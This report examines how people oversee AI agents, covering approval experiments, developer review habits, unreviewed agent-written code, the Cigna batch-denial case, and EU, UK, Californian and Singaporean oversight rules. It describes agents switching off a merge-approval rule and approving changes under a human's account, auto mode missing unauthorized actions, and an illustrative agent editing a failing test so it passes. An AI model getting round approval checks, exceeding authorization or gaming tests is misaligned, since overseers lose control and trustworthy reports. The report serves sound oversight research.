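Those experiments date from 2020 to mid-2023 and mostly used older kinds of AI. Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2026), in *AutoAnalysis*, found the same pattern in newer studies of generative AI. People working with AI again did better than people alone (g = 0.53) but worse than the better of people or AI alone (g = −0.35). The combinations did better when people and AI handled different parts of a task. AI agents selected the studies and extracted the results, and the researchers checked only 30 papers at each stage, so individual figures may contain errors. The experiments in both analyses also vary widely, so their average can't predict what will happen with refunds.

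Most of the people in the earlier meta-analysis could replace the AI's answer with their own. If a reviewer can only stop actions, adding one to an automated check can't let more bad commands through, though the review takes time and may block good actions. If the reviewer can also allow what the check has blocked, the losses in the meta-analysis become relevant. Yan's participants, for example, approved nearly half of the bad actions that a model had referred to them.

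### What approval is for

One position, which Anthropic has adopted, is that automated checks should replace routine approvals. By November 2026, interactive Claude Code sessions on every plan started in auto mode, according to the *Claude Code Complete User Handbook* (2026). The 1,053-person experiment is the best evidence for this position. The developer Simon Willison agrees that auto mode is better than constant prompts, but points out that it would still let 11% of those dangerous commands through. He prefers to run agents without access to data or tools that could cause harm.

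An automated check can also have gaps that its catch rate doesn't show. OwnYourAI's *Measuring the Permission Gate* summarizes an independent stress test of 253 actions, in which auto mode missed 81% of those that went beyond what the user had authorized. The testers made the instructions deliberately ambiguous, so this isn't a rate for ordinary work. Many of the misses were file edits that never reached the check. Anthropic's earlier article explains that auto mode lets agents edit files inside the project freely because users can review those edits later, but this is reasonable only if somebody does review them.

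Another view is that people should review only high-stakes decisions. Anthropic still recommends that users review changes to important live systems themselves, and its earlier article conceded that auto mode is arguably a step backward for someone who reviews every action carefully. TinyFish's newsletter proposes concentrating review on the actions that are hardest to reverse. Reviewers may be more careful in such cases, since 76.6% of the practitioners surveyed said they look more closely at requests to write, delete or gain wider privileges. But the commands in Anthropic's experiment were clearly dangerous, and the testers still approved 86% of them. High stakes don't make reviewers more careful if the prompt looks like the fifty before it. No study described here has measured how well people review a few important actions in their own work, with enough time and information, so a company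 that relies on this arrangement should test it with seeded errors.

Approval can also mainly establish who is responsible. Some laws require a human decision-maker whatever the catch rate, and a customer who has wrongly lost money needs someone who can put it right. These are good reasons to name a responsible person, but that person doesn't have to approve every action. The retailer could hold a manager responsible for the refund limit, the choice of automated check and the results of its tests, all of which the manager can control. Someone who approves 200 refunds a day with a catch rate of 14% would take the blame for errors they had little chance of noticing. Anyone who later reads the approval log could also mistake their signatures for evidence that the agent is safe.

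## What approvers at work receive

In the experiments described so far, researchers mostly decided what reviewers saw and how they had to respond. At work, employers and software vendors decide this, and the reviewer often has other work to do. There are still few field studies of people who approve agents' work, and most cover software development.

### What a person needs in order to oversee an agent

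Passi and Singh, whose report the research institute Data & Society published in July 2026, observed researchers at the biology laboratory mentioned earlier, who test how well agents such as Claude Code and Codex do ordinary lab work. They argue that effective oversight has four components:

- **Knowledge:** the person understands what the agent can do, where its limits are and how it tends to fail.
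- **Observation:** the person can see enough of what the agent did, including its intermediate steps and assumptions.
- **Control:** the person can restrict the agent's tools and data, or forbid certain actions.
- **Timely intervention:** the person can stop, redirect or reverse the work before an error spreads.

Intervention depends on the other three, since a pause button is little use to someone who can't tell that anything is wrong. In the systems Passi and Singh observed, builders mostly provided ways to intervene and neglected knowledge and observation. Passi and Singh suggest this is partly because a confirmation prompt is easier to add than a usable account of what the agent has done.

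One of the laboratory's tasks shows how much knowledge a reviewer may need. The agent had to label whether a fruit fly's leg was on the ground or moving through the air in each frame of a video. Tracking software first converted the video into leg positions. The agent then had to calculate the leg's speed from those positions, smooth out the noise, and label the leg as moving whenever its speed was above a cutoff of 20. The labels made sense only while the fly was walking, and a second file recorded whether it was walking in each frame.

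Ryo, the project's lead researcher, checked the early steps quickly by plotting the positions of the left and right front legs over two seconds. A walking fly's legs alternate, so one line should rise as the other falls. If the lines moved together, the data was wrong before the agent labeled anything.

But Ryo also described an error that this plot would not reveal. Python numbers the first item in a list 0, while MATLAB numbers it 1. If an agent passes frame numbers from one to the other without adjusting them, every label shifts by one frame. The program still runs without errors, and the plot still looks plausible. To find the error, a reviewer has to know that the two programming languages count differently and compare the labels with the right frames.

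Few people who approve an agent's work have all the advantages that the laboratory's reviewers had. The reviewers' job was to find agents' mistakes, they had the data and the logs, and they could reject a result without delaying anyone else. They also chose the tasks and knew what a correct method looked like.

### Developers' rules of thumb

Software developers review agents' work while trying to finish their own. For *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice*, Dhanorkar, Passi and Vorvoreanu (2026) interviewed 17 experienced developers in July and August 2025. Twelve of the developers worked at Microsoft, as did the researchers.

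The developers rarely watched an agent as it worked. They preferred to agree on a plan with it, give it small tasks and check the result. Checking was still laborious because they had to understand code they hadn't written. If they found a fault and asked the agent to fix it, they felt they had to read everything again, since the agent might have changed other parts too. Dhanorkar and colleagues identified four rules of thumb that developers used to reduce this work:

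| Rule of thumb | Example from the interviews | When it can fail |
|---|---|---|
| The plan shows what the agent did | One developer read the plan and said, "I don't care what it does in between" | The agent departs from the plan |
| Code that passes its tests is correct | One found test results easier to review than the code | The tests don't cover the fault |
| A quick look will reveal any problem | One skimmed the names and inputs of functions, then the agent's summary of its changes | The fault is inside a function that looks sensible from outside |
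| It is reasonable to trust the agent on unfamiliar matters | One said of an unfamiliar code library, "I never used it, so yes you are right!" | The agent is wrong about something the developer can't judge |

Dhanorkar and colleagues regard these rules as necessary adaptations, not laziness. The rules make sense when little is at stake, and some developers did review more carefully when the stakes were higher. One let agents "run wild" on prototypes, while another read and approved every line of code that had to work with a larger system.

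The rule about unfamiliar matters is the hardest to defend, because developers check less when they are least able to notice an error. Reading more doesn't necessarily help. One developer released a feature in Go, a programming language they had not known a month earlier, and said, "I reviewed every line and they looked legit." Another gave the same prompt to two agents and was more confident when they agreed. Agreement is some evidence, but weaker if both agents tend to make the same mistakes.

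The interviews record how some developers say they review, but they don't measure how many errors get past the developers' rules. The participants worked mostly at well-funded companies and gave agents fairly small tasks, so reviewers elsewhere may find the work harder.

Distrust of agents doesn't necessarily change how people check their work. *Plausible Is Not Enough* (2026) surveyed 239 practitioners, most of whom said they initially trusted pull requests written by AI less than those written by people. But they reported a largely similar range of checks for both, and largely similar technical reasons for stopping a review.

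### How often people step in

Evidence from outside software development comes mainly from *Measuring Agents in Production* (Pan, Arabzadeh and colleagues, 2025), which surveyed 306 people building agents and interviewed 20 teams between April and November 2025. It focuses on 86 surveyed systems that were in use or in pilot trials, in fields such as finance, technology and healthcare. Respondents could skip questions, so each result covers fewer than 86 systems.

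Respondents reported the number of steps for 60 systems, and 68% of these ran for at most ten before a person intervened. Only 31 respondents described how they evaluated their agents, and they could choose more than one method. Of these, 74% had people judge the outputs, 52% used language models, and 42% used fixed rules. Some of the interviewed teams had a model rate its confidence in each response, and experts then reviewed the low-confidence responses and a random sample of the others.

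These figures show that teams rely heavily on people, but they don't measure how carefully people review. The 74% is a share of systems rather than outputs, so a team that checks one output in a hundred could count the same as a team that checks all of them. It also includes evaluation during development, before anyone used the agent. With 31 answers, even a random sample would have a margin of error of about 15 percentage points, and this sample was not random.

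Pan and colleagues' main results don't include how often reviewers were right, how long they spent on each case or how many cases they handled. In some jobs, reviewers would struggle to find out whether they were right. The team behind one agent that helps clinicians obtain insurance approvals learned of errors only through later consequences, such as financial losses or delays for patients.

### Code merged without a recorded review

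Public software projects leave more evidence, because GitHub keeps the comments and approvals on each pull request. *These Aren't the Reviews You're Looking For* (Duma, Wróblewski and colleagues, 2026) examined 33,596 agent-written pull requests in popular projects, including some that maintainers had not merged. Of these, 61% had no recorded review, 23% had reviews only from AI agents, and 16% showed some human participation.

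Duma and colleagues counted every pull request without review comments as unreviewed, because they couldn't tell whether a maintainer had read a change before merging it without comment. The 61% can therefore include changes that someone read.

Comparing agent-written code with human-written code helps, but the result depends on what researchers count. *On Autopilot?* (Gao, Banyongrakkul and colleagues, 2026) checks for comments or reviews from anyone other than the submitter. *3100 Opinions on Code Review in an AI World* (Agarwal, Miller and colleagues, 2026) tracks projects over time. *Let's Make Every Pull Request Meaningful* (2026) reports who made each merge.

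| What the researchers counted | Agent-written or agent-assisted | Human-written |
|---|---|---|
| No visible human participation, merged or not, in the same projects (Duma and colleagues) | 70% | 69% |
| Merged with no comment or review from another person (Gao and colleagues) | 79% | 20% |
| Merged with no human review, early 2026 (Agarwal and colleagues) | close to the human rate | about 14% |
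| Examined only by the developer who wrote the code or invoked the agent (Agarwal and colleagues) | 40% | 22% |
| Merged by the account that submitted it (*Let's Make Every Pull Request Meaningful*) | 78% | 58% |

The 79% covers changes that people made with an agent and submitted from their own accounts. Gao and colleagues also looked at changes submitted by bot accounts, and only 83 of the 4,751 merged ones (1.7%) had no human comment or review. Part of the difference probably comes from how reviews are counted. An agent-written change that a developer reads line by line and submits personally counts toward the 79% if nobody else reviews it, but the same change counts as reviewed if a bot account submits it and the developer comments on it.

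Agarwal and colleagues found that the share of merged agent-written pull requests with no human review fell from over 50% in mid-2025 to near the rate for human-written ones by early 2026. But many of the reviewers were the developers who had invoked the agent. If they count as authors checking their own work, agent-written code still gets less independent review than human-written code.

Even when a human comments on a pull request, the comment may not assess the code. Duma and colleagues found that about a quarter of human comments on agent-written pull requests gave instructions to an agent, such as a request to fix a failed check, compared with fewer than 2% on human-written ones. *Why Are Agentic Pull Requests Merged or Rejected?* (2026) examined 364 merged agent-written pull requests by hand and found no round of feedback and no changes by a reviewer in 79% of them. The code in these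 pull requests may have gone unread, or a reviewer may have read it and found nothing to change.

Some projects are stricter with agents than with people. In the five projects that *Merged, Not Measured* compared, maintainers merged 12% of agent-written pull requests that had no approval from another account, but 61% of the human-written ones. Human authors merged most of that 61% themselves. When another account had approved the change, merge rates were almost the same, at 95% and 96%.

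Records can also mislead by showing an approval when a person may not have made the decision. At the fintech startup that Manji studied, the platform required every change to the main codebase to be approved by an account other than its author's. From October 3 to 16, 2026, all 263 merges (excluding routine bot updates) met this requirement. In 71 of them, the only valid approval came from a coding agent using the account of Manji, who was the technical lead. Manji had made some of these decisions personally and left others to the agent, but kept no record of which.

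Similarly, the record of who merged a pull request doesn't show whether a person reviewed it. *Collaborator or Assistant?* (2026) found 54 pull requests that an automated account had merged, and a person had already completed a review of 33 of them.

Together, the studies show that a large share of agent-written code enters projects without a recorded independent human review, but they can't show how much of it nobody read. To find out, researchers would have to observe reviewers or ask them soon after each merge.

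### Insurance denials signed in batches

In March 2023, Patrick Rucker, Maya Miller and David Armstrong reported in ProPublica on PXDX, a claims system at the US health insurer Cigna. Doctors using it quickly signed off on large numbers of decisions that software had prepared. The system predates today's AI agents, but approving an agent's work is a comparable task.

The software checked each claim against a list of tests and procedures that Cigna accepted for the patient's diagnosis. If the claim didn't match the list, a company doctor signed a denial of payment. Former employees told ProPublica that the doctors signed these denials in batches without opening the patients' files. One former employee said it took about ten seconds to submit 50.

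According to internal documents that ProPublica obtained, Cigna's doctors denied more than 300,000 claims in this way over two months in 2022, spending an average of 1.2 seconds on each, or about 100 hours in total. They may have reviewed a few claims carefully, but if a proper review takes two minutes, they could have given one to at most 1% of the claims, even if they had spent no time on the rest.

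Cigna called the reporting biased and incomplete. It said the system sped up payment for routine services, used simple code matching rather than AI, and did not deny anyone care because the review took place after treatment. A patient could still be left with the bill. The average review time shows that the doctors' signatures were very weak evidence that a doctor had considered the individual patient. It doesn't show how many denials were wrong, since simple code matching could be right most of the time.

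The doctors would have learned of few of the errors. ProPublica reported that Cigna expected only 5% of patients to appeal denials of one test it considered adding to the system. If most patients who receive a wrong denial pay the bill or give up, a low number of successful appeals is weak evidence that the decisions were good.

In May 2023, a committee of the US House of Representatives asked Cigna for information about the system. Patients sued the company in California that July, and in March 2025 a federal judge dismissed some of their claims but allowed others to proceed.

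### What it costs to refuse

In the Cigna case, refusing meant declining to sign the denial that the software had prepared. The table compares this with the other cases.

| | Biology laboratory | Interviewed developers | Fintech startup | Cigna doctors, as reported |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| What the reviewer saw | Output files and plots | Plans, changed code, test results and the agent's summary | Changed code, test results and findings from review agents | Batches of claims that software had flagged |
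| What the reviewer could open | The data and the agent's logs | The code and a display of the agent's steps | The code and real data to test it on | Patient files, which doctors reportedly left closed |
| Time | No limit reported | Their own choice, with pressure to work quickly | A median of 6.5 approvals on days with any | An average of 1.2 seconds per claim |
| Power to refuse | Yes | Yes, for their own work | Usually, but some merges came before approval | Formally yes |
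| Cost of refusing | Another run | Another round of instructions and reading | A delay and another review | Opening a file, which takes far longer than signing |

Reviewers could formally refuse in every case, but this power depends on when they are asked. During an urgent security repair at the fintech startup, agents switched off the approval rule for individual merges and then restored it. Over five days, 17 changes entered the main codebase or the live product without prior approval. Reviewers later approved 13 of them and never approved the other four. By then, they could ask for corrections but could no longer keep the changes out.

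A reviewer also has to record a refusal in a way that stops the action. One of the startup's engineers approved two changes on the condition that somebody fix a misleading figure. The platform recorded these as ordinary approvals, and the changes went in without the fix. Manji concludes that a reviewer with a condition should use the option to request changes, which the platform does not count as an approval.

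Refusing to sign burdens the reviewer immediately, while a missed error usually harms someone else later. If signing takes 1.2 seconds and opening a file takes two minutes, checking one doubt takes as long as signing 100 times. Employers that measure reviewers by the number of cases they complete give them even more reason to sign without checking, though none of these studies measured how such targets affect the review of AI agents.

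Agents can increase the workload too. *Who Pays the Review Cost?* (2026) cites Zhong and colleagues' analysis of 278,790 review conversations, in which people went through 11.8% more rounds of review for AI-generated code than for human-written code. At the fintech startup, merges rose from about 45 to 129 a week over the study, although a backlog accounted for part of the rise. One engineer there said the effort had shifted from reading code toward making decisions, such as whether to block a change.

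Passi and Singh recommend that organizations give reviewers dedicated time, training and staff, and specify who can stop an agent, withdraw its access, demand a rerun or contest a result. They warn that without these measures, a reviewer can become a "moral crumple zone", a person who takes the blame for a failure that others had more power to prevent.

A company can estimate how much time its reviewers will need before it appoints them. The online retailer expects 200,000 refund requests a year, or about 800 per working day. One person who reviews for seven hours a day would have about 31 seconds for each. Spending two minutes on every request would take almost 27 hours a day, which would require four full-time reviewers. A single reviewer could spend two minutes on about 210 requests a day, and the retailer would have to decide how to handle the other 590.

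## What the law expects a human reviewer to do

Employers decide how much time and information their reviewers get, but some laws set a minimum. The European Union's AI Act requires that a reviewer be able to check an AI system's work. EU and UK data protection law and California's privacy rules place extra duties on a company if no person really considered the individual case. None of these laws requires reviewers to catch a minimum share of errors.

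Many agents fall outside both the AI Act's oversight rules and the data protection rules. The AI Act's oversight rules cover systems it classes as high-risk, such as those that assess people's creditworthiness or screen job applicants. The data protection rules cover decisions with legal or similarly significant effects. Refusing a loan would usually have such an effect, but deciding a dispute over a $40 refund rarely would.

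### The EU AI Act: being able to check

Article 14 of the AI Act mostly binds the provider, which is the company that develops a system and puts it on the market. The European Commission's *Article 14* gives the text as it stood on July 27, 2026. Providers must design high-risk systems so that people can oversee them effectively. "As appropriate and proportionate", they must also enable the people assigned to this job to:

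- understand what the system can and can't do, and monitor it for anomalies
- remain aware of automation bias
- interpret the output correctly
- disregard, override or reverse the output in any particular situation
- stop the system safely

All five requirements concern what the reviewer is able to do. A provider could probably meet them with a system that lets a reviewer open and reverse every decision, even if the reviewer never opens one.

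Article 14 requires people to verify a result only when a system identifies people remotely from biometric data, as face recognition does. Nobody may act on a match until at least two competent people have separately verified and confirmed it. This rule does not apply in policing, migration, border control or asylum where EU or national law considers it disproportionate.

The item on automation bias is unusual because it turns a psychological finding into a legal duty. *Automation bias in the AI Act* examines how hard this duty would be to enforce, and argues that the Act's focus on providers neglects bias caused by the system's design and the setting in which people use it. Awareness of the bias may not help much, since warning people about the system's errors made little difference in the experiment described earlier.

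The European Commission's *Article 26* covers this setting at least in part. Deployers, the organizations that use the system, must assign oversight to people with "the necessary competence, training and authority, as well as the necessary support". They must also monitor the system according to the provider's instructions and keep any logs under their control for at least six months. The article doesn't require anyone to read the logs case by case, and it leaves deployers free to organize their own resources. A regulator could argue that a reviewer with one second per case lacks "the necessary support", but the text doesn't specify a time or workload.

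Articles 14 and 26 don't apply yet. They were due to apply to uses such as lending and hiring from August 2026, but the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) postponed this to December 2, 2027. For AI in regulated products such as medical devices, the date is now August 2, 2028. The regulation cites late technical standards as one reason for the delay. It doesn't change the wording of either article, but it weakens a more general duty to train staff. Companies previously had to ensure that their staff understood AI well enough, and now have to take measures to support that understanding.

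A high-risk system already on the market when the rules start to apply will be exempt until its design changes significantly, although providers and deployers of systems intended for public authorities must comply by August 2, 2030. An agent's exemption will depend largely on whether a new model version counts as a significant change.

A company can't avoid the Act by adding a human reviewer. Under the European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026), as summarized by the law firm Arthur Cox, human involvement has no effect on whether a system counts as high-risk. In data protection law, by contrast, a person's involvement can take a decision outside the rules altogether.

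### Data protection law: considering the case

Article 22 of the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) gives people the right not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing if it has legal or similarly significant effects on them. There are exceptions for contracts, decisions authorized by law and explicit consent. The human reviewer's actions matter because a company doesn't need an exception if it can show that a person made the decision.

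The leading ruling concerns SCHUFA, a German credit agency. A lender refused a woman a loan after SCHUFA supplied a score predicting whether she would repay. SCHUFA argued that it had only calculated a number and that the lender had made the decision. In December 2023, the Court of Justice of the European Union held that calculating the score was itself an automated decision if the lender "draws strongly" on it. The German court that referred the case had found that a low score led to refusal in almost all cases. The Court of Justice was also concerned that loan applicants would otherwise have less legal protection, because a lender usually can't explain a score that another company calculated.

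The ruling makes it harder to use an employee's signature as proof of a human decision, because the court looked at how much the outcome depended on the score. But the court didn't set a threshold for "strongly" or describe an adequate review. It also left unclear how it would treat a reviewer who examines every case carefully and nearly always agrees with an accurate system.

Regulators have described adequate review in more detail. In a 2019 post, the UK's Information Commissioner's Office (ICO) summarized its own guidance and that of the European Data Protection Board, which brings together the EU's regulators. Under that guidance, reviewers must check the system's recommendation rather than apply it routinely. They must weigh and interpret it, and they need the authority and competence to go against it.

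The UK has since put part of this into statute. Under Article 22A of the UK GDPR, a decision is solely automated "if there is no meaningful human involvement in the taking of the decision". Erskine-Fox explains in *Automated decision-making in a post-DUAA world* that the new provisions took effect on February 5, 2026, and that they replaced a general ban on such decisions with rules that allow them subject to safeguards.

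The statute doesn't list what a reviewer has to do, so the ICO's *What does the UK GDPR say about ADM?* (2026), which it published as a draft on March 31, fills in the details. (ADM stands for automated decision-making.) The reviewer should:

- review the decision at a point when the review can affect the outcome
- be able to influence the outcome
- have the discretion and authority to change the decision
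- have the training to understand the system's logic, outputs, limitations and risks
- take into account the data and factors behind the decision

Under the draft, reviewers are expected to meet these criteria for every decision they make about a person. Occasional spot checks aren't enough, because the unchecked decisions have no human involvement. Designing the system or typing in the data doesn't count as involvement either. The ICO also tells organizations to keep a record of how the reviewer was involved.

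In one of the ICO's examples that passes the test, a clocking-in system flags an employee as repeatedly late, and a manager reviews the attendance data before deciding to issue a warning. In an example that fails, a bank's system sets credit limits from customer profiles, and nobody looks at a case unless the customer challenges it.

The ICO asks for more than Article 14 of the AI Act, because it expects the reviewer to consider each case, not just to be able to. But a UK company whose reviewer doesn't meet this standard hasn't necessarily broken the law. In most cases it can treat the decision as automated, provided it tells people about the decision, lets them give their side, and gives them a way to obtain human intervention and contest the result. A company has a problem if it relies on a nominal reviewer and offers none of these safeguards. In May, the ICO (2026) reported evidence that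 organizations implement meaningful human involvement inconsistently.

### California: what the reviewer must know, analyze and be able to change

California's privacy regulator uses a similar test. Its rules cover automated decision-making technology, which they define as technology that processes personal information and replaces human decision-making or substantially replaces it. A business falls under the definition if it uses the technology's output to make a decision without human involvement. Faegre Drinker (2025), a law firm, quotes the three conditions for involvement. The reviewer must:

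- know how to interpret and use the output to make the decision
- review and analyze the output, along with any other information relevant to making or changing the decision
- have the authority to make or change the decision based on that analysis

The second condition is the most demanding. A reviewer who reads only the system's recommendation doesn't meet it if other relevant information exists, such as an applicant's bank statements. The rules don't specify how long the analysis should take or how accurate it should be.

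The regulator narrowed the definition in May 2025 after broad criticism of an earlier draft. Manatt's *California Finalizes Rules on Automated Decisionmaking, Risk Assessments & Cybersecurity Audits* confirms that the final version leaves out decisions with human involvement. The rules took effect on January 1, 2026. Businesses that were already using the technology for significant decisions, such as those about loans, housing or jobs, have until January 1, 2027 to comply.

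If nobody is involved in the required sense, the business has to notify consumers and generally let them opt out. It can avoid offering the opt-out by letting consumers appeal to a person with the authority to overturn the decision. According to the National Law Review, this person must consider the information the consumer submits. The reviewer may therefore see evidence that the system never had, such as proof that a debt on the applicant's record belongs to someone else. But the reviewer sees only the decisions that people appeal, which may be a small share of the wrong ones, as the Cigna case suggested.

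Consumers are poorly placed to enforce the test. Whether they receive a notice depends on how a reviewer handled their case, which they can't observe. A business that wrongly believes its reviewers analyze each case won't send the notice that might have prompted a consumer to ask questions.

### Guidance written for agents, and guidance that leaves them out

Lawmakers wrote all of these rules for automated systems in general. In January, Singapore's digital ministry (MDDI) announced voluntary guidance specifically for agents in *Singapore Launches New Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (2026). The current version, dated May 20, is the *Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (2026) from the IMDA, the government agency responsible for information technology and media.

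The framework recommends choosing the points at which an agent needs human approval, because people can't continuously oversee every agent workflow at scale. These points include high-stakes decisions, irreversible actions such as payments, and unusual behavior, such as choosing a delivery route twice as long as the median. Users can add their own, such as purchases above a certain amount. If the approver can't be reached, the system should block the action by default.

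IMDA also advises companies to keep approval requests short and clear, without long logs or raw data, and to include the risk or a confidence score. This makes a request easier to read but not necessarily easier to verify. In one of IMDA's case studies, CodeBuddy, a coding agent from the Chinese company Tencent, explains complicated commands in plain language. For a database backup, it tells the user that the original database will not change. A user who can't read the command has to trust the explanation. A short request with a link to the underlying record would avoid this problem.

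Unlike the laws above, the framework recommends testing whether oversight works. It suggests tracking how often reviewers reject or change an agent's actions and how long they take, and looking for reviewers whose decisions differ sharply from everyone else's. IMDA says only that a low override rate "may signal" rubber-stamping. The framework's list of audit methods doesn't include seeded errors.

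On April 17, 2026, the Federal Reserve and two other US banking regulators replaced their guidance on the risks of the quantitative models that banks use. The Federal Reserve's *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2026), known as SR 26-2, recommends comparing a model's outputs with what later happened. It also recommends "effective challenge", meaning critical analysis by independent experts with enough standing to bring about changes. A bank that followed this advice would learn much more about a system than it could from a summary.

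But SR 26-2 excludes generative and agentic AI as "novel and rapidly evolving", and leaves banks to choose suitable controls through their own governance. The guidance therefore covers a traditional credit-scoring model but not an agent that reads the score and decides on the loan. Hsu and colleagues argue that the exclusion has made it harder for regulators to discuss agent risk with banks and compare deployments. The exclusion has less practical effect than it might seem to, because the guidance isn't enforceable even for the models it covers, though regulators can still act against illegal or unsafe practices.

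### One credit manager with a dashboard

Suppose the online retailer also lets customers pay in installments, and an agent decides 400 credit applications a day. Each afternoon, before any answers go out, a credit manager sees one line: "400 applications, 120 refused, 0 policy exceptions". The manager can confirm the whole batch or send it back, but can't open an application. If the retailer operated in each of these places and the decisions were significant enough for the rules to apply, the results would probably be as follows:

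| Rule | Is the dashboard enough? | What would be enough |
|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, from December 2027 | No, because the manager can't interpret or override any single decision | Training, authority, support, access to each application and a way to stop the agent, even if many files stay closed |
| EU data protection law | No, because the outcome depends almost entirely on the agent | A person who weighs each case and can change the result, or a legal exception with its safeguards |
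| UK data protection law | No, because the manager doesn't consider the data behind any decision | A review of each application before the answer goes out, or treating the decisions as automated and providing the safeguards |
| California's rules | No, because the manager analyzes no information about the applicants | Analysis of the agent's output and other relevant information for each decision, or notices with an opt-out or appeal |
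| Singapore's framework (voluntary) | Not for approving high-stakes decisions, though it could help with monitoring | Clear requests for approval at chosen points, and regular audits of the reviewers |
| US banking guidance | It sets no test for agents | If the lender is a bank, whatever its own governance requires |

Giving the manager a button that opens each file might satisfy the AI Act, but it wouldn't satisfy the UK test unless the manager used it. If the manager read 20 files a day, the other 380 decisions would still be automated. Reviewing all 400 at two minutes each would take more than 13 hours a day, which is enough work for about two full-time reviewers. A retailer that doesn't want to pay for them can still use the agent in the UK or California, but it has to tell customers that nobody reviewed their applications in the required sense and give them the rights that follow.

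The UK and California tests concern what reviewers consider and what they have the power to change. Two reviewers who opened every file could therefore satisfy both tests and still miss half of the wrong refusals. The AI Act comes closer to setting a standard of performance because it requires that people can "effectively" oversee a system. The Commission must issue guidelines on applying Articles 14 and 26, and these could explain how a company should show that its oversight is effective.

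### Whether these rules legitimize bad systems

Ben Green, who studies governments' use of algorithms, argues that policies requiring human oversight can do harm. In *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022), he surveyed 41 such policies and compared what they expected of people with research on how people use algorithms. He concluded that people mostly can't perform the oversight the policies assign them. The policies create a false sense of security, because an agency can defend a faulty algorithm by pointing out that a person makes the final decision. If the algorithm causes harm, the agency and the vendor can blame that person.

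Green wrote about government, but data protection law and California's rules give companies a similar incentive, because adding a reviewer can free them from having to notify people or offer them an appeal. If the reviewer is ineffective and no regulator looks closely, the applicant gets neither a proper review nor the rights that would have come with an automated decision. The experiments on catch rates support Green's first point for some kinds of review, though people did much better in others.

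Green proposes that before adopting an algorithm, an agency should have to justify using one at all and show evidence that people can oversee it in the way proposed. The public should then be able to review and approve that justification. For the retailer, the equivalent would be to test the credit manager on refusals already known to be wrong before launching the agent. None of the binding rules in the table clearly requires such a test.

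The best reply comes from the legal scholar Johann Laux in *Institutionalised Distrust and Human Oversight of AI* (2023). He accepts that reviewers are unreliable but denies that this makes oversight requirements useless. He argues that institutions should expect overseers to fail and build in checks on them, as democracies do with officials. The two-person rule for biometric matches is one such check. It works best when both people can examine the original images, since two people reading the same dashboard would miss the same errors.

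The AI Act also gives oversight a more modest role than the policies Green criticizes. Article 14 directs it particularly at risks that remain despite the Act's other requirements. *How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?* (2025) lists these requirements, which include risk management, record keeping, accuracy and cybersecurity. A provider therefore can't offer a reviewer as a substitute for a sound system. Dropping the oversight requirement would leave the other safeguards in place, but nobody would have a legal duty to ensure that people can inspect and reverse the system's decisions.

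Laux's reply is convincing where a failed check has consequences, such as withdrawing the agent or adding reviewers. It is weaker where the law requires only that a person take part, because a company can then comply without finding out whether its reviewers catch errors. Requiring evidence before adoption, as Green demands, would fix this problem and is compatible with Laux's proposal. The retailer could also gather that evidence fairly quickly, since a reviewer spending two minutes on each of 100 seeded applications would finish in less than four hours.

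## Linking each claim to evidence the agent did not write

A reviewer with two minutes per refund can't read a long log, but may have time to check the agent's main claims if software has already found the records that could prove them wrong. This approach treats a report as a list of separate claims and compares each with a record the agent didn't write.

### Checking one refund claim by claim

The procedure has five steps:

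1. Split the report into claims that could be true or false separately.
2. Classify each claim as an action, an outcome or a non-action (a statement that the agent did not do something).
3. Name the record that would settle the claim, and who writes that record.
4. Compare the claim with the record.
5. Mark the claim as supported, contradicted or without a record.

Zhao argues that four things should be settled before anyone reaches a verdict: the policy and its version, the actions and dates covered, the records and who wrote them, and the rule for deciding. Otherwise, a reviewer who can't find a mail receipt may decide afterwards that the agent's own log entry is enough.

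Suppose the retailer's UK branch receives this report about a lamp that a customer said arrived broken: "£120 refunded under policy, customer notified, no other account changed". The policy allows a refund of up to the price paid if the item arrived damaged and the customer complained within 30 days of delivery. The report contains seven claims.

| Claim | Type | Record, and who writes it | What the check finds | Verdict |
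|---|---|---|---|---|
| The agent refunded £120 | Action | Payment record (payment provider) | One completed payment of £120 on this order | Supported |
| The refund was no more than the price paid | Outcome | Order record (order system) | The customer paid £120 | Supported |
| The customer complained in time | Outcome | Delivery record (courier) and message (ticketing system) | Six days after delivery | Supported |
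| The lamp arrived broken | Outcome | Photograph (customer) | A cracked base | Needs judgment |
| The customer was notified | Outcome | Mail receipt (mail service) | The message bounced | Contradicted |
| No other account changed in the customer database | Non-action | Account-access log (database) | Changes to this customer's account only | Supported |
| No other account changed in the loyalty-points system | Non-action | None, because this system keeps no log | Nothing to check | Without a record |

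The payment check has to list every payment on the order, or it would miss a second £120.

The mail receipt contradicts the report, but the agent may have made an honest mistake. Its log would show that it sent the message successfully, because the bounce came later. If the message had arrived, the receipt would have been evidence that it was delivered, but not that the customer had read it.

Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich measured thousands of reports, counting a claim such as "I did not modify the config" as supported if the agent's log had no entry involving the file. The manager needs the database's own log because the agent's may be incomplete. Even with that log, the manager can't verify the whole claim about other accounts, because nobody can check the loyalty points.

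Only the claim about the broken lamp needs judgment. A photograph can show a cracked base but not whether the courier or the customer cracked it. Software can put the photograph, the courier's notes and the customer's earlier claims side by side, but the manager has to decide whether the story is believable. The manager also has to arrange another way to reach the customer and decide whether the gap in the loyalty records matters for a £120 refund.

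Checks that start from the report can't find what the report leaves out. If the agent had also given the customer a £20 voucher, all seven verdicts would be the same. Zhao recommends comparing an agent's log with an independent record in both directions. The retailer can do the same with reports by listing every payment, voucher, message and account change made under the agent's credentials during the case, and flagging any that the report doesn't mention.

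### Extracting evidence from a coding agent's log

For code, much of the evidence is in the agent's log, mixed with the agent's own words. In November 2026, Estes and colleagues proposed a method for separating the two, based on their list of what code reviewers need to know.

Software numbers the steps in the log and uses fixed rules to sort them into types, such as reading a file, searching, editing, undoing an edit and running a test. It also records which commands succeeded and which tests failed. It then builds a short summary for the reviewer that cites the source of every item and separates the agent's explanation from the results that tools returned.

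The method treats tests with particular care. For each check that ran after the agent's last edit, the summary gives the result, who wrote the check, and whether the agent changed it between runs. An invented summary of a fix to the retailer's refund software might read:

- Agent's explanation: a rounding error caused the wrong totals (step 14).
- Observed: the project's 42 existing tests passed after the last edit (step 61).
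- Observed: one test written by the agent failed, the agent edited the test, and it then passed (steps 48, 52 and 60).

The report "all tests pass" would be true, but the last item gives the reviewer a reason to open the edited test. The agent may have corrected a mistake in the test or removed the part that exposed the fault.

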